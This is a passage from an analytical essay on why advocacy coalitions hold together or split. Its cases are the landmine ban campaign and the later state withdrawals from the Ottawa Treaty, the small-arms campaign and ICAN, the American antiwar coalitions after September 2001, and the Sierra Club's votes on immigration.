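Chomsky's complaint about the freeze applies here too, because banning one weapon does not stop the wars. Brem and Rutherford also warned that armies might replace mines with new weapons that harmed civilians at least as much. But the campaign had a narrower goal and made real progress towards it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports, based on the ICBL's annual monitoring, that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

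### A membership rule for governments

The ICBL and its allies also applied a membership rule to governments. In May 1996, UN talks that required consensus ended with modest limits on mines, including a ban on undetectable ones that states could postpone for nine years. Canada then invited governments to a meeting in Ottawa that October and circulated a final declaration beforehand. Governments willing to sign it came as participants, and the others as observers. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them all to return in December 1997 and sign a complete ban.

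The final negotiations, in Oslo, did not require consensus, and the negotiators refused to weaken the text for the United States. In December, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, in which each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. The weapon and the campaigners were the same as in the UN talks nineteen months earlier, so dropping the consensus requirement probably explains much of the difference in outcome. Governments had to accept the ban before they could take part, so this condition, unlike Gensuikyo's "any nation" rule, did not divide existing members.

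This rule left out the governments whose agreement mattered most. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the strictest terms applied to countries that already wanted them.

### The quarrels over the Nobel Prize

In October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to the ICBL and to Williams. Nearly four months later the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel Prize Sets Off a Land Mine* reported that the coalition was in open dispute. Williams was entitled to half of the $1 million prize and had not decided what to do with it, which angered members who had assumed that all of it would go to the movement. They were also fighting over who should hold the campaign's half. Members of the steering committee turned down at least two offers to put that money in trust, so the Nobel Committee kept it.

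Others resented the credit. Many people in the campaign thought at least half a dozen individuals had been crucial and that it was wrong to honour only one. Some believed Williams had lobbied for the prize, which she denied.

The worst break was between Williams and Muller. Muller's foundation had hired Williams, paid her a salary of more than $60,000, and given the campaign more money than any other member. The campaign had no headquarters and in practice had depended on one founder to employ its most important staff member. Williams cut ties with the foundation, the two stopped speaking, and Muller indicated that the foundation would put its resources into American politics and keep only "a seat at the table". Rädda Barnen also scaled back, but said its priorities had changed.

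These disputes were mostly about money, recognition and personality, but one was about policy. Muller thought American participation was crucial and had been courting the Pentagon and a hesitant President Clinton. Williams thought an American signature would be welcome but not vital, and had called Clinton "a weenie" just after the award. Muller believed the insult had badly damaged the work in Washington. SANE's leaders had similarly worried about losing access to officials. But Muller and Williams were arguing over how to get mines banned, and neither wanted the ICBL to take a side on a war, an election or an ideology. The episode did not involve an outside conflict, so it is poor evidence that the ICBL could survive one.

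The quarrel did not stop the treaty. By Williams's count, about 20 more countries agreed to sign between the prize announcement and the ceremony in Ottawa, and the treaty took effect in March 1999, after the required 40 ratifications. The campaign's loose structure had made the prize money harder to handle, but it also let national campaigns carry on without Muller's foundation. Williams gave up daily coordination and, according to the Women's Peace Conference, became a campaign ambassador in February 1998. A dispute over an earlier Nobel Peace Prize did more damage. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Northern Irish peace activists Betty Williams and Mairead Corrigan fell out over the money within months of winning the 1976 prize, and the dispute eventually ended their movement.

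### Small arms and the advantage of an easy target

Campaigners against small arms tried to repeat the ICBL's success. They held their first joint working session during the treaty signing in Ottawa, and in May 1999 they launched the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA) to prevent the spread and unlawful use of weapons such as rifles and machine guns. Human Rights Watch was a core member of both campaigns, and Canada, Norway, Belgium and South Africa supported both. Like the landmine campaign, IANSA was a loose network, but its organisers deliberately made it more inclusive.

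The small arms campaign achieved much less than the landmine campaign. The UN conference on small arms in July 2001 produced a programme of action that was not legally binding. Both campaigns were loose networks, and many of the same people and governments supported them, so a loose structure alone cannot explain the landmine campaign's success.

Brem and Rutherford, who wrote just before the conference, emphasise the difference between the two campaigns' targets. The ICBL could demand a ban with no exceptions because few people outside the armed forces wanted to keep antipersonnel mines. Police officers, soldiers, hunters and householders all use guns legally, so small-arms campaigners had to distinguish lawful from unlawful ownership and trade. They faced opposition from arms exporters and gun lobbies as well as the major powers. Unlike landmine campaigners, they also could not avoid the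 argument over gun control in the United States, where it was already one of the most divisive issues in domestic politics.

Governments had also hardly discussed whether landmines were legal before the early 1990s, and few had a settled position to defend. Rutherford reports that Mark Gwozdecky, who coordinated the Canadian foreign ministry's work on mines, said in Ottawa in December 1997 that negotiators had little to distract them because the arms control agenda had been bare.

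But the breadth of IANSA's agenda was partly a choice. Critics said that it covered "virtually everything that comes under the umbrella of human security", and Brem and Rutherford urged its leading members to set priorities. In 2003 IANSA, Amnesty International and Oxfam began a separate campaign, Control Arms, for a treaty on international arms transfers. This demand was narrower and left domestic gun laws alone. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text in March 2013, its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority within days. The campaign took ten years and won regulation rather than a ban. Still, campaigners did better with the same kind of weapon once they had narrowed their demand and escaped the consensus rule, so the way they organised seems to have mattered as well as the weapon they targeted.

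### ICAN and the nuclear version

The closest copy of the ICBL was the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician active in the physicians' movement against nuclear war, proposed it in 2005 after a review conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. He named the landmine campaign as the model. The Medical Association for Prevention of War, an Australian group that also belongs to the ICBL, helped launch ICAN in Melbourne in 2007.

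ICAN made a simple demand, a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It had a steering group of established organisations and a small staff, while partner organisations ran their own national campaigns. By 2017 it had 468 partners in 101 countries. Like the ICBL, it talked about what the weapon does to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian consequences of a nuclear explosion, at which scientists and aid agencies explained that no health service could cope with one. The campaigners did not have to agree on whether Washington or Moscow was more to blame for the arms race.

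In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Japan's main antinuclear organisations had played only a small part in it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. As with landmines, a willing majority of governments had acted despite the objections of the powers that owned the weapon.

The humanitarian framing could not keep alliance politics out of the campaign for a nuclear ban. Canada and Norway could renounce antipersonnel mines and remain in good standing with NATO, but the nuclear ban treaty forbids its members to host nuclear weapons or help anyone threaten to use them, while NATO relies on American nuclear weapons. Among NATO members, only the Netherlands joined the negotiations, and it voted against the treaty. Norway, which had hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear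 weapons, stayed away. ICAN kept its members together, but its demand for a ban forced NATO governments to choose between the treaty and their existing defence policy.

### Five governments leave the Mine Ban Treaty

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 confronted the ICBL with the kind of outside conflict it had not faced in the 1990s. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports that Russian forces have adapted commercial drones to scatter them in and around the city of Kherson. Ukraine belonged to the treaty but asked the United States for antipersonnel mines and received them in November and December 2024. Since then, photographs and videos have increasingly indicated that Ukrainian forces are using such mines, though the scale is unclear.

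In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's government soon announced that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

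Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs argues in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that Russia's war has profoundly changed the country's security environment, and that leaving lets Finland plan for mines to supplement its other defences. All five governments gave similar reasons. They had accepted the ban when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. The war raised the value they placed on any weapon that might slow an attack, so they could leave even if their view of the humanitarian harm had not changed.

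Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) explains that a country at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. This rule stops a government from dropping the ban when it is most tempted to, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave before a war starts, as the five did.

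President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 proposing withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, and on 21 July Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations until the end of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its members rejected the move that December at a meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". That is a fair description, since the treaty binds Ukraine but not Russia. The counterargument is that a ban on a weapon means little if it lapses whenever a war starts.

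Governments disagreed over how strongly to object to the withdrawals. Some of those in Geneva acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, and the final report expressed only "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. According to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*, 162 states remained in the treaty in mid-2026.

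The casualty figures do not yet show an effect from the withdrawals. The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, and attributes the rise largely to Myanmar's civil war and Syrians returning home.

### How the campaigners responded

The ICBL could hardly avoid taking a position on mines, even if it took none on who should win the war. On 1 April 2025, ICBL (2025) strongly condemned Finland's withdrawal plan and called on its leaders to reconsider. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025), produced by the campaign's research arm, called Ukraine's suspension unlawful. In November, five disarmament coalitions and 77 organisations from 39 countries also called the suspension unlawful in the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension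 of the Mine Ban* (Human Rights Watch, 2025), and described other countries' withdrawals as "highly regrettable".

Unlike Gensuikyo, which had wavered over the Soviet tests in 1961, the ICBL applied its rule even to Ukraine, which was defending itself against invasion. This consistency protected the claim that the ban was about the weapon, not the user. It was also uncomfortable, because most of the legal criticism necessarily fell on Ukraine and its neighbours. Russia had never joined the treaty and so could not break it, although campaigners condemned its conduct too.

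People with firm views on the war could still support the ban, as an appeal by 101 Nobel laureates shows. The laureates, whose appeal the ICBL endorsed, criticised Russia and the United States and warned against withdrawal. They included Lech Wałęsa, the former president of Poland, and Oleksandra Matviichuk, a Ukrainian human rights lawyer who has publicly called for weapons for Ukraine. Matviichuk's signature is not evidence that she opposed Ukraine's suspension, because the appeal dates from 17 June 2025, more than a month before Ukraine announced that decision.

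In Finland, several groups campaigned against withdrawal. The Peace Union of Finland (Suomen Rauhanliitto) opposed it outright in its *Lausunto* (2025), a response to the government's consultation. Amnesty International Finland (2025) wrote that the government's own bill seemed to contain stronger arguments against leaving than for it. It also quoted parliament's defence committee, which had earlier described withdrawal as a question of Finland's long commitment to international law as well as of military technique.

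SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace and security organisation, made a defence case against leaving the treaty. It wrote that Finland was already among the world's leaders in using obstacles to slow an enemy, so antipersonnel mines would probably add little, while leaving was likely to do significant damage. The ICBL had succeeded in the 1990s by moving the debate away from military strategy, but campaigners close to the Russian border had to win an argument about defence.

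The joint statements identify who agreed, but not how much disagreement there was. The ICBL has hundreds of member organisations, and most are not among the 77 signatories. Some may have objected to criticising Ukraine, while others may have been busy or content to let the coalition sign for them. Human Rights Watch mentions no resignations over the issue, but it co-founded the campaign and was trying to demonstrate broad opposition. Without a list of those who declined to sign, or records of the debates among campaigners in Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine, it would be wrong to conclude that the members were united. It is safer to say that the war drove governments out of the treaty without publicly splitting the coalition that had campaigned for it.

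### Arming Ukraine

The war was much harder for groups with a wider purpose, such as peace organisations, which could not easily avoid the question of whether other countries should send Ukraine weapons. Supporters argued that Ukraine had a right to defend itself, that Russian occupation brought killings and deportations, and that refusing to send arms would in practice help Russia. Opponents argued that more weapons would prolong the killing and strengthen the arms industry, and might lead to fighting between Russia and NATO and then to nuclear war.

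In Britain, the Stop the War Coalition opposed arms deliveries to Ukraine, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament joined it in marches for peace talks. The Ukraine Solidarity Campaign, which several trade unions supported, demanded more weapons for Ukraine. In Germany, the politician Sahra Wagenknecht and the feminist publisher Alice Schwarzer launched a petition in February 2023 against further escalation of arms deliveries, and held a large rally in Berlin. Some peace campaigners who shared their doubts about weapons stayed away because they thought the organisers had not clearly excluded the far right.

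Some Ukrainians also objected to Western peace groups. In July 2022 a group of Ukrainian feminists published a manifesto defending armed resistance, in response to Western feminists who had called for an end to the war and opposed rearmament. Havel had been similarly wary of Western campaigners in his 1985 essay. But Ukraine's small pacifist movement rejected all military resistance, so Western groups on both sides could cite Ukrainians who agreed with them.

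A campaign against a single weapon could avoid much of this. In July 2023 the United States decided to send Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which had merged with the ICBL in 2011 but kept a separate campaign, condemned the decision. Its members could object to that shipment whatever they thought of the tanks and air defences that other countries were sending.

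ICAN's members could similarly disagree about the war in Ukraine and still work together. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation on ICAN's steering group, accepted that arms could be delivered to Ukraine under certain conditions. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, also on the steering group, opposes militarism on principle. Neither had to give up its position to campaign against nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear threats did fall within ICAN's core demand, and ICAN condemned them. The governments that had joined the prohibition treaty were more cautious. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, they condemned all nuclear threats, whatever the circumstances, but did not name Russia.

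## The September 2001 attacks and the American antiwar coalitions

One of the American coalitions that split after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 opposed the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the others opposed the wars that followed the attacks. None of them campaigned about a technology, but they matter here because sociologists were interviewing, surveying and observing their members as they split, whereas the evidence on Gensuikyo and SANE consists mostly of documents and later memories.

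### Three weeks in Washington

In *Global Justice Protesters Respond to the September 11th Terrorist Attacks*, Gillham and Edwards (2003) followed the Mobilization for Global Justice, an event coalition that had planned a week of protests in Washington against the annual World Bank and IMF meetings. One of the researchers was already studying the movement when the attacks came. In the next two weeks, they interviewed six leaders from four advocacy groups and sat in on three decision-making meetings. They also monitored the groups' websites and email lists for two weeks before and after the attacks.

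The coalition wanted the two institutions to open their meetings to the public, cancel poor countries' debts, end policies that restricted access to food, water and health care, and stop funding destructive projects. Delegates from small groups met weekly in a "spokes-council" that worked by consensus, and no member had to support an event it disliked. The AFL-CIO sponsored the legal rally planned for 30 September but not that day's planned blockades. Anarchists in the Anti-Capitalist Convergence were preparing a more confrontational protest. The AFL-CIO and the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, were more closely involved with such groups than they had been at the Seattle protests of 1999.

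The coalition had called a press conference for 11 a.m. on 11 September, a block from the Capitol, but it never took place. The next day the AFL-CIO's staff decided to withdraw, and on 13 September they told the other groups sponsoring the legal events. Those present agreed to announce nothing until Monday the 17th, so that the whole coalition could meet first and the groups that were leaving could leave together. But the AFL-CIO's president, John Sweeney, announced the withdrawal on the 14th. Friends of the Earth, Oxfam, Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the Christian anti-hunger group Bread for the World quickly withdrew too.

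About 150 people came to the emergency council on 15 September. After three hours they dropped the demonstrations but kept a "People's Summit" and a prayer vigil. They also declined to endorse the peace marches that other groups were organising, because they could not consult the sponsors and donors around the world who had backed a protest about debt and trade. Moberg's *Show Stopper* reports that many groups similarly said they had no mandate to switch to the subject of war. Some strategists also feared that a switch would look opportunistic.

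There was a reasonable case for switching from protesting the World Bank to opposing a war in Afghanistan. The war was weeks away, while protests against the World Bank could wait until the following year, and some members believed that American economic and foreign policy had helped create the conditions for terrorism. But members disagreed about the war. Moberg found that even the unions differed. The Machinists called for "vengeance", while the president of the Steelworkers warned against harming innocent people in response.

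Those who wanted to oppose the war did so under other names, as peace groups had over Lebanon in 1982. The Washington Peace Center held a march on 30 September, and several of the Mobilization's members quietly encouraged people to go. The International Action Center launched a coalition called ANSWER (Act Now to Stop War and End Racism), whose march on 29 September drew several thousand people. Most of the Mobilization's members refused to support it because they considered the International Action Center autocratic and remembered that it had featured a speaker favourable to Saddam Hussein's regime at a protest during the 1991 Gulf War. The anarchists turned their planned blockade into an antiwar rally, burned an American flag, and marched to the World Bank without a permit. About 1,000 people took part, and nearly as many police were waiting for them.

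The indoor events went ahead, and organisers added sessions on the causes of terrorism to the teach-in, some led by Noam Chomsky and the historian Howard Zinn. The AFL-CIO had planned to send volunteers to 10,000 union households to recruit marchers. Instead, it had them ask for donations of blood and money for the victims, who included 634 union members.

Gillham and Edwards explained these different responses by what each group needed from its own supporters. The unions and environmentalists had only recently added global finance to their older aims. They had spent months separating their legal rally from the anarchists' plans, and after the attacks neither the press nor their own members were likely to notice the distinction. If they had marched, they might have lost credibility with politicians on all their other issues. The anarchists had supporters who expected defiance and would have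 accused them of selling out if they had stayed home. Two non-radical groups, Essential Action and Global Exchange, also stayed involved. Both had secure funding and ties to the Green Party, so they did not have to worry about offending Democrats.

The two sociologists returned to the case in a 2011 article. Its title attributes the coalition's dissolution to "legitimacy management" and the "preservation of exchange relationships". Exchange relationships here are an organisation's dealings with those it depends on, such as donors, members and political allies. On this account, each organisation protected relationships that mattered more to it than the coalition did. The opt-out rule had let members disagree about tactics, but it could not help once merely being associated with other members became harmful.

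The collapse is weak evidence for this explanation, because even a united coalition might have called off its march. The World Bank and IMF had cancelled the meetings that the protesters were targeting, and grounded flights kept trainers from reaching a camp for activists. The members' opposite responses are more informative, because all of them faced the same shock in the same city.

### From trade to war

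Many activists who had opposed the World Trade Organization then spent the next few years opposing the war in Iraq. In *Spillover or Spillout?*, Hadden and Tarrow (2007) compared the American global justice movement, which stagnated, with its European counterpart, which flourished, and collected data on organising in Seattle after 1999. They attributed the American stagnation to a more repressive atmosphere towards transnational protest, politicians' efforts to link such protest to terrorism, and what they called "spillout", in which activists move to a related movement and leave the first one hollow.

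An outside conflict can weaken a coalition through spillout even when every member takes the same side. Activists have limited time, and they give it to the more urgent cause.

Navrátil (2010), in *Between the Spillover and the Spillout*, pointed out that Hadden and Tarrow had counted protests and assessed coalition strength only in the movement that lost people, without tracing its coalitions into the antiwar movement. His own study of Czech activists between 2003 and 2009 covered both movements, following the subjects of their protests, their choice of partners and how they described themselves. The Czech movement's public protests largely shifted to war, but its members still thought of themselves as opponents of neoliberal globalisation. Navrátil concluded that the spillout was only partial, and that a shared identity can outlast a movement's visible activity.

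In *The Legacy of "Anti-Globalization"*, the writer Mark Engler also disputes the idea that the movement ended in 2001. He notes that attendance at the World Social Forum, the movement's main international gathering, grew from about 12,000 in January 2001 to around 60,000 a year later and as many as 150,000 by the middle of the decade. In the United States, unions and activists protested in Miami against a planned free-trade area for the Americas, which later collapsed. The attendance figures fit Hadden and Tarrow's contrast between the United States and the rest of the world better than Engler allows. He is more persuasive in arguing that the groups in the movement survived and kept some of their ties. After September 2001, however, the movement could no longer bring them all together in one place in the United States and attract attention.

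### Win Without War

By late 2002 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and ANSWER was organising the largest marches. David McReynolds of the War Resisters League, who had taken part in the arguments over the 1982 disarmament rally, said in The Nation's *A Hundred Peace Movements Bloom* that "ANSWER's monopoly has to be broken". But most of the organisers in the article also thought that a liberal movement that tried to isolate the far left would never become broad.

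Opponents of the war built two alternatives. United for Peace and Justice, originally called United for Peace, brought traditional peace groups together with students, antiracist campaigners and mainstream organisations. Win Without War, launched on 11 December 2002, sought to attract people who would never have gone to an ANSWER march. According to Salon (2002), its founding members included the National Council of Churches, the National Organization for Women, the civil rights organisation NAACP, the Sierra Club, the online campaign group MoveOn and Veterans for Common Sense.

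The founding announcement, which Global Policy Forum (2002) preserves, made a modest core demand for a diplomatic solution and time for UN weapons inspectors to do their work. Pacifists could support that, and so could people who considered Saddam Hussein dangerous and wanted Iraq disarmed. The Nation's *Mainstreaming the Antiwar Movement?* quotes one organiser as saying they were trying to "spread as wide a net as possible", and contrasts their message with declarations that only attacked American imperialism.

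David Cortright, a veteran of the nuclear freeze campaign, recruited the coalition's members. Van Dyke and Amos cite a 2010 study by Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer, who found that past collaborations and the social connections of five key activists explained which organisations joined. These activists allowed national organisations with little else in common to agree on a platform quickly. The founders could also choose whom to approach, so they probably had less need for an exclusion rule like the one that had divided SANE. However, a coalition built from its founders' contacts will tend to miss people they do not know. No union had joined by the launch, although talks with labour officials had begun.

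MERIP (2003) reported that up to one million people took part in the coalition's "virtual march" on Washington on 26 February 2003. A virtual march suited supporters who wanted to object to the war without appearing alongside groups with other messages. When the invasion began in March, the coalition had to avoid seeming hostile to the soldiers. Boston University's *Win Without War Faces War With a Three-Prong Plan* describes candlelight vigils, a network for sending messages of support to the troops, and a citizens' declaration against the doctrine of striking first.

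Win Without War failed to prevent the Iraq war but survived it, and its purpose changed. On its website, the coalition describes itself as promoting "a more progressive national security strategy" and fighting distortion by the right. That aim makes sense for a permanent organisation, but it gives a conservative who doubted the war little reason to join.

### Two rival coalitions

United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER sometimes cooperated, but their alliance broke down. To study the effects, the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas surveyed people at demonstrations and mapped the links between organisations from 2001 to 2007 (*Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, 2008). The crowds at the rival coalitions' protests differed in political attitudes, commitment and the organisations they belonged to, but not significantly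 in demographics.

The split weakened ties between former partners. It also gave groups outside the quarrel a chance to become go-betweens, which limited the damage to the movement. The American network had many organisations that depended on neither side. In Japan, by contrast, most go-betweens had lost their positions after 1963, when parties and unions controlled so much of the movement.

### Leaving without a quarrel

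The change of government harmed the antiwar movement more than its internal feud did. *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (Heaney and Rojas, 2011) draws on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators, interviews with leaders and observation of protests from 2007 to 2009. Many Democrats had joined the protests partly out of hostility to the Republicans. They withdrew as their party won elections, even though the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued.

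The withdrawal came in stages. According to Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, the pair's later book describes the 2006 midterms, which gave Democrats control of Congress under a Republican president, and Barack Obama's election in 2008 as two blows from which the movement never recovered. Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* adds that activists were leaving even as President George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq and Democrats in Congress voted to pay for the war.

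An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if nobody changes their mind about the war or objects to anything the coalition says. Suppose 100 people attend a march, which takes each of them 5 units of effort. For 60 of them, opposition to the war is a motive with a strength of 6. The other 40 are Democrats, whose opposition to the war has a strength of 3 and whose opposition to a Republican president has a strength of 4, for a total of 7. When a Democrat takes office, their second motive disappears. The remaining 3 is less than the effort required, so they stay at home.

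The marchers who remain are more likely to distrust both parties. If 30 of the original 100 did, and all 30 stayed, their share of the crowd rose from 30% before the election to half afterwards. Speeches and slogans will probably shift towards their views, which gives the absent Democrats another reason not to return. Heaney and Rojas found a similar pattern, in which broad coalitions weakened and smaller, more radical ones formed. In February 2010 United for Peace and Justice told its members that it would become a looser network.

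*Social Movements in a Polarized America* (2015), the closing chapter of the book by Heaney and Rojas, attributes the collapse to many separate decisions by activists, organisations, legislators and funders. The collapse did not require party leaders to strike a deal with the movement and then betray it. People tended to hold their party identity more strongly and for longer than their identity as opponents of the war, so when the two conflicted, they usually sided with the party. None of the usual rules would have prevented this. Even a neutrality rule would not have helped, because the coalition had not offended these members.

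Critics on the left and the libertarian right called this hypocrisy or blind partisanship. The Democrats who left could reply that Obama had spoken against invading Iraq in 2002, and they might reasonably have expected more from a sympathetic president than from another march. According to a passage from the book in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, many former antiwar activists also turned to health care reform, which had a real chance for the first time in fifteen years. Obama weakened this defence by sending more troops to Afghanistan in 2009, when the movement was least able to object.

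Party loyalty was not the only cause of the decline. The 2015 chapter acknowledges that activists were exhausted after years of protest and that money became scarce after the financial crisis. But it argues that these pressures should have affected everyone, whereas the decline was disproportionately among Democrats. This is good evidence that party mattered, but it cannot fully separate loyalty to a party from trust in its policy. Democrats who believed that Obama would end the Iraq war had a policy reason to stop marching, and people of other parties were less likely to believe he would.

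Surveys at protests also include only people who attend, so researchers must infer why others stayed away. Marcetic (2018), in *Who Killed the Antiwar Movement?*, reports that the pair questioned thousands of protesters between 2004 and 2010, in what they describe as the largest survey of participants in any American movement. But all those protesters lived through the same change of government, and nobody can observe how the movement would have developed if the Republicans had won in 2008.

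*Party in the Street* (Heaney and Rojas, 2015) compares the antiwar movement with the conservative Tea Party and the left-wing Occupy Wall Street. Econlib (2015) quotes the book's conclusion that the antiwar movement had closer ties to the Democrats than Occupy did, but much weaker ties to its party than the Tea Party had to the Republicans. The comparison suggests that movements differ in how much a party's fortunes affect them. It does not test what would have happened to the antiwar coalitions if their party had lost.

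The pattern is not universal, since protest against the Vietnam War grew under a Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson. One possible reason is that the parties overlapped more in the 1960s, as a researcher argues in UConn Today's *Study: Political Polarization Drives People to Protest*. Many liberals were Republicans and many conservatives were Democrats, so opposing the president did not mean helping the other side in the same way. PsyPost's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States* reports three more recent large studies in which feeling threatened by the opposing party, more than attachment to one's own, made Americans likely to protest. If so, a coalition whose members mostly fear the same party should expect to shrink whenever that party loses.

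The obvious protection is to recruit from both parties, as The American Conservative's *Antiwar Dems Should Court Republicans, Not Alienate Them* advised opponents of the 2026 war with Iran. Such a coalition would still lose some members at each change of government, but not everyone would leave at once. It would also have to keep together people who see each other's parties as the threat.

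## Environmental groups, immigration and the Gaza war, 1996–2026

The Sierra Club, the largest environmental organisation in the United States, held three divisive votes on immigration between 1998 and 2005. Like SANE, it is not strictly an issue coalition, because it has individual members. They belong to local chapters, elect the national board and can force a ballot on policy by collecting signatures, so a determined minority could keep reopening a question that the leaders wanted to close.

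The immigration question grew out of an older worry about population. In 1968 the Sierra Club published *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning about overpopulation. According to *How the Sierra Club Learned to Love Immigration* (Mock, 2013), John Tanton chaired the club's population committee from 1971 to 1975 and later founded several of the main American groups that campaign against immigration. The club's *Population Control and Immigration* acknowledges that it had a national policy of greatly limiting immigration from 1989 to 1996. In 1996 the board replaced that policy with a neutrality rule.

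Robbie Cox, who was president of the club from 1994 to 1996, explained the decision to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, in *Former Sierra Club Director Discusses Hostile Takeover Attempt by Anti-Immigrant Activists*. He said the board had not seen convincing evidence that immigration harmed the American environment, and it feared that allies in Congress would start to see the club as anti-immigration. The board had also begun working closely with the Congressional Black Caucus and the environmental justice movement, which fights pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

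Cox described the neutrality rule as a refinement of existing policy and said that immigration had never been a focus of the club's work. But by the club's own account, the rule reversed its policy, so members who wanted lower immigration could reasonably feel that the board had taken something away from them.

### The 1998 ballot

Those members formed Sierrans for U.S. Population Stabilization (SUSPS) and collected about 1,300 signatures in a club of roughly 550,000, enough to put a measure called Alternative A on the ballot. It would have committed the club to seeking lower net immigration. The board answered with Alternative B, which reaffirmed neutrality and directed the club to address the causes of population growth worldwide through access to birth control, economic security and equality for women.

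The Los Angeles Times article *Sierra Club to Remain Neutral on Immigration* sets out the case for restriction. The United States had 4% of the world's people but used about 25% of its resources, so a larger American population would do unusual damage. Immigrants and their children accounted for more than half of the country's population growth. Supporters of Alternative A, including the biologist E. O. Wilson and Earth Day founder Gaylord Nelson, thought it dishonest to campaign against overpopulation while ignoring its main cause at home.

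Many environmentalists replied that immigration policy only moved people, and the environmental problems they caused, from one place to another. Carl Pope, the club's executive director, called for "birth control, not border patrols". The club's president, Adam Werbach, and other leaders also thought a vote for restriction would wreck their efforts to reach minority communities, which suffered most from pollution. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether immigration was an outside conflict, as feminists in the 1970s had disagreed about whether abortion was one.

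Neutrality won by 60.1% to 39.2%. Counts of the votes range from 78,069 to nearly 85,000, but turnout was about 15% either way. Alternative B was endorsed by 27 chapters and Alternative A by none, according to High Country News' *Give me your tired, your poor, your huddled masses*. More than 100 members had resigned over the controversy by the previous autumn, and 80% of them opposed restriction. That is a tiny loss for a club of this size, although it leaves out anyone who let their membership lapse.

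The club's leaders took sides in the debate. Werbach threatened to resign if Alternative A passed, and declared afterwards that there was "no place in the Sierra Club for blaming immigrants". When a reporter asked whether immigration should have limits, he said the club took no position. SUSPS complained that the club had used staff time and money against it, and that putting two measures on the ballot had denied members a simple yes-or-no vote. The neutrality rule did not satisfy all of SUSPS's opponents either. Catherine Tactaquin, an immigrant-rights campaigner who had served on the population committee, told Mock that some directors tried to keep the restrictionists in the club after their defeat. She said this was the last straw for her, and she left.

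Both sides had money behind them. The investor David Gelbaum, whose gifts to the club eventually exceeded $100 million, said he had told Pope in 1994 or 1995 that the club would never get another dollar from him if it came out against immigration. His statement is quoted in *A Brief Chronology of the Sierra Club's Retreat from the Immigration-Population Connection*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration. The warning came before the neutrality rule, so it may have influenced the leaders, but it cannot explain why most of the members who voted agreed with them. On the other side, a former club officer who sat on the board of an anti-immigration group put more than $100,000 into the campaign for Alternative A.

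### The 2004 board election

SUSPS next tried to change the board. Ben Zuckerman, an astronomer and a leading restrictionist, had campaigned for a seat on the issue of immigration and lost. In 2002 he won with a statement that discussed college campuses and conservation funding but not immigration. Two more candidates backed by SUSPS, Paul Watson and Doug LaFollette, won seats in the same way in 2003. Watson, the leader of the marine conservation group Sea Shepherd, pointed out in a speech that only 8% of members had voted, so a few thousand new members could change the club's agenda.

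Five of the fifteen seats on the Sierra Club's board were up for election in 2004. If immigration restrictionists had won all five, they would have held an eight-seat majority. Anti-immigration websites published instructions on how to join the club and whom to vote for. Thirteen former club presidents signed a warning letter, and volunteer leaders organised a campaign called Groundswell Sierra.

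More than 22% of the 757,000 members voted, a record. Each of the leadership's candidates received over 110,000 votes, while Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado and the best-known restrictionist, received 13,090, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Migrant Slate Rejected by Sierra Club* (2004). Grist's *Sierra Clubbers vote down immigration initiative* reported that restrictionists forced another ballot on policy in 2005 and lost by more than five to one.

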